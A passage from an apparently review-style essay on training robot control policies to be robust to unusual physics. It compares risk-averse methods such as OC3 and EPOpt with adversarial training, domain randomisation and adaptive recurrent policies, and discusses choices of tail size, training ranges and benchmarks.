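Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on a half-cheetah, a walker and a hopper that has to get past a slippery block. Each robot had two source distributions. One was a truncated normal, like EPOpt's, and the other mixed common values with rare ones, such as a half-cheetah torso mass of 1 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. The competing methods trained options for the average case, for the worst model at each step, or with EPOpt at α = 0.1. Every method was run with 36 random seeds, compared with four or five runs in the other two studies.

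For each robot and distribution, they set the floor at the best CVaR that any competing method had reached. OC3 met it in 213 of 216 training runs, and its average return was higher than that of EPOpt and the worst-model method. These results suggest that an engineer can improve the worst returns without giving up as much of the average as EPOpt does. However, the test conditions favored OC3, because the floor came from methods that were already trained. Someone starting from scratch would have to guess a suitable floor or train the other methods first.

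With ordinary friction, the hopper trained for average performance leaned forward and jumped easily over the block, but on rare icy ground the same movement made it slip and fall. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright. On ordinary ground it hopped onto the block and slid across. On ice it stopped in front of the block, so it avoided falling but did not finish the task, which may not be what the user wants.

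Hiraoka and colleagues also widened the parameter ranges after training and drew the test models uniformly. When the ranges were wide, OC3 did better than the policy trained for the average. They left EPOpt out of this test, so the advantage may come from the constraint, the emphasis on the tail, or both. They replaced impossible values, such as negative friction, with 0.0001. If the half-cheetah's friction range were doubled, almost a quarter of the draws would take that value, so the widest tests partly measure how well the robot copes with nearly frictionless ground.

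### Adversaries and learned models

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train the policy alongside an opponent that applies forces to destabilise the robot and gains whatever reward the robot loses. EPOpt's hard cases are models whose properties, such as a heavy torso, stay fixed throughout an episode. An opponent can push whenever the robot is least stable, and it needs no source distribution over masses. The experimenter must still limit the force, because an opponent with unlimited strength could topple any robot.

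The two methods prepare a policy for different changes, and neither is clearly better overall. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, training against an opponent that interfered with the robot's actions kept slightly more policies within the cost limit than domain randomisation did. Those tests included neither EPOpt nor external forces, so they are only indirect evidence. The original method may be hard to reproduce from its description alone, since Pinto helped reproduce it for *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020).

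Foffano and colleagues generate hard cases with a diffusion model, which they refit to new trajectories from the training environment as the policy improves. They report that their method consistently beats leading robust methods on standard simulated robots when physical parameters change. Because the method does not require an ensemble of masses or frictions, any protection against a wrong mass has to come from the generated trajectories, which may include movements the training simulator would never produce. As with DR-SAC's autoencoder, the size and kind of the diffusion model's errors probably matter as much as the CVaR objective.

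Han and colleagues compare their method, which treats model uncertainty and chance separately, with ordinary Q-learning and with distributionally robust methods that use KL and Wasserstein sets. They report advantages in two small experiments and in hedging financial options. Their theory covers finite sets of states and actions, so the results apply only loosely to a robot whose torso mass differs from the one assumed in training.

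### How broad the source distribution is

Training on more than one model improved robustness most reliably in these studies. Packer and colleagues' policies usually lost much of their success when trained on the default physics and tested on the random version. Training on the random version restored most of that success, even without EPOpt, and sometimes raised success on the default version too. It also changed how the robots moved. Half-cheetahs took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but harder to topple.

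The shape of the training distribution matters as well as its range. Hiraoka and colleagues trained a half-cheetah on normal distributions of torso mass, friction and damping. Switching the mass to a uniform distribution over the same range makes some masses up to 4.4 times as likely, which is within the factor of 10 that CVaR at α = 0.1 covers. Switching all three parameters makes some combinations about 71 times as likely, which exceeds that factor. An engineer who has no reason to think extreme values are rare could therefore train on a uniform distribution from the start, as Packer, Jiang and their colleagues did.

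A lower α cannot make up for a training range that is too narrow. If friction never falls below 0.5 in training, the worst 10 per cent and the worst 1 per cent of episodes both come from floors with friction of at least 0.5. The robot may still learn a cautious gait that happens to work on ice, much as EPOpt's hopper tolerated different torso masses after training at a single mass. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that such accidental robustness does not extend far beyond the training range.

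### The risk level and the size of the tail

All three comparisons with EPOpt used α = 0.1, and Jiang and colleagues report that this value was close to the best for nearly all their training environments. But the number of episodes in the tail may matter as much as α. Rajeswaran and colleagues had 24 tail episodes per update at the same α.

Packer et al. and Jiang et al. used only ten tail episodes per update. Packer et al. spent the first 10,000 episodes on the warm start at α = 1, which left 50 updates on the tail, or 500 tail episodes in all. Rajeswaran et al. trained their policies on 2,400 tail episodes after the warm start. Small batches may therefore explain the weaker results in the later studies as much as the choice of objective does. A fair test would give each method the same number of simulated episodes and tune the batch size separately for each.

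MRPO's κ plays a role similar to α. Among fixed values on the hopper, the lowest, 5, gave the best average performance, and the highest, 60, gave the best performance in the worst tenth of cases. Raising κ gradually during training did best on both measures. CeSoR's gradual schedule for α also outperformed using a low α from the start, but only when combined with a sampler. Both results support shifting training towards the worst cases slowly, once the policy can do the task.

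### Whether the policy can recognise its environment

A robust policy may accept lower returns in many models to avoid failing in a few. A policy that recognises its environment can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a motor's wires may be crossed, so the same command turns a wheel left in one model and right in another. No fixed response works in both, whatever the value of α, but a policy with memory can try a small command and observe which way the wheel turns.

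Packer and colleagues tested this idea with RL², a method that gives a recurrent network its previous actions and rewards. The network keeps its memory for two episodes in the same model, so it can use what it learns about the physics in the first episode during the second. With A2C, RL² succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes inside the training range. An ordinary recurrent policy, without the extra inputs or the memory across episodes, succeeded in 72 per cent.

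Keeping the memory for a single episode raised RL²'s success rate to 65 per cent, but extending the memory to five episodes lowered the rate to 41 per cent. Longer histories contain more information about the model but apparently made the network harder to train. RL² did solve the pendulum, with nearly 100 per cent success inside the range and 82 per cent outside it. The adaptive policies in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* were more successful.

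A policy does not always need explicit memory, because the current state can reveal something about the environment. A robot that detects its foot sliding can respond to ice without knowing the friction coefficient. OC3's policy also receives a running total of its costs. In the half-cheetah task, one of the policy's two options handled running, and the other steadied the body, mainly when the physical parameters took rare values.

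### Shared benchmarks and physical robots

These studies are hard to compare because each chose its own parameter ranges, simulator and measure of success. For the hopper, for example, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied friction from 1.5 to 2.5, while Jiang and colleagues' hardest tests used values from 0.2 to 0.5. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice of testing each method in one-off environments against a single kind of uncertainty. They offer a common benchmark of more than sixty tasks, with disturbances to the observed state, reward, actions and environment. They found significant weaknesses in all the standard and robust algorithms they tested on it.

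Rajeswaran, Packer, Hiraoka, Jiang and their colleagues all ran their tests in simulation. The hardware successes that Aljalbout and colleagues list, such as walking robots and racing drones, came from domain randomisation. They show that training on a broad ensemble can be enough for a physical robot, but not whether training on the ensemble's worst episodes would have helped.

One successful transfer would not settle that question either, because one robot represents only one of the models a policy might have to control. Suppose one policy fails on 25 per cent of the robots it might run on and another fails on 5 per cent. Either would probably work on the first robot an engineer tries. On ten robots with independently varying loads and wear, the chance of working on all ten is about 6 per cent for the first policy and 60 per cent for the second. A hardware test of tail training therefore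 needs many different robots, or one robot tested under many different loads, friction levels and battery voltages.
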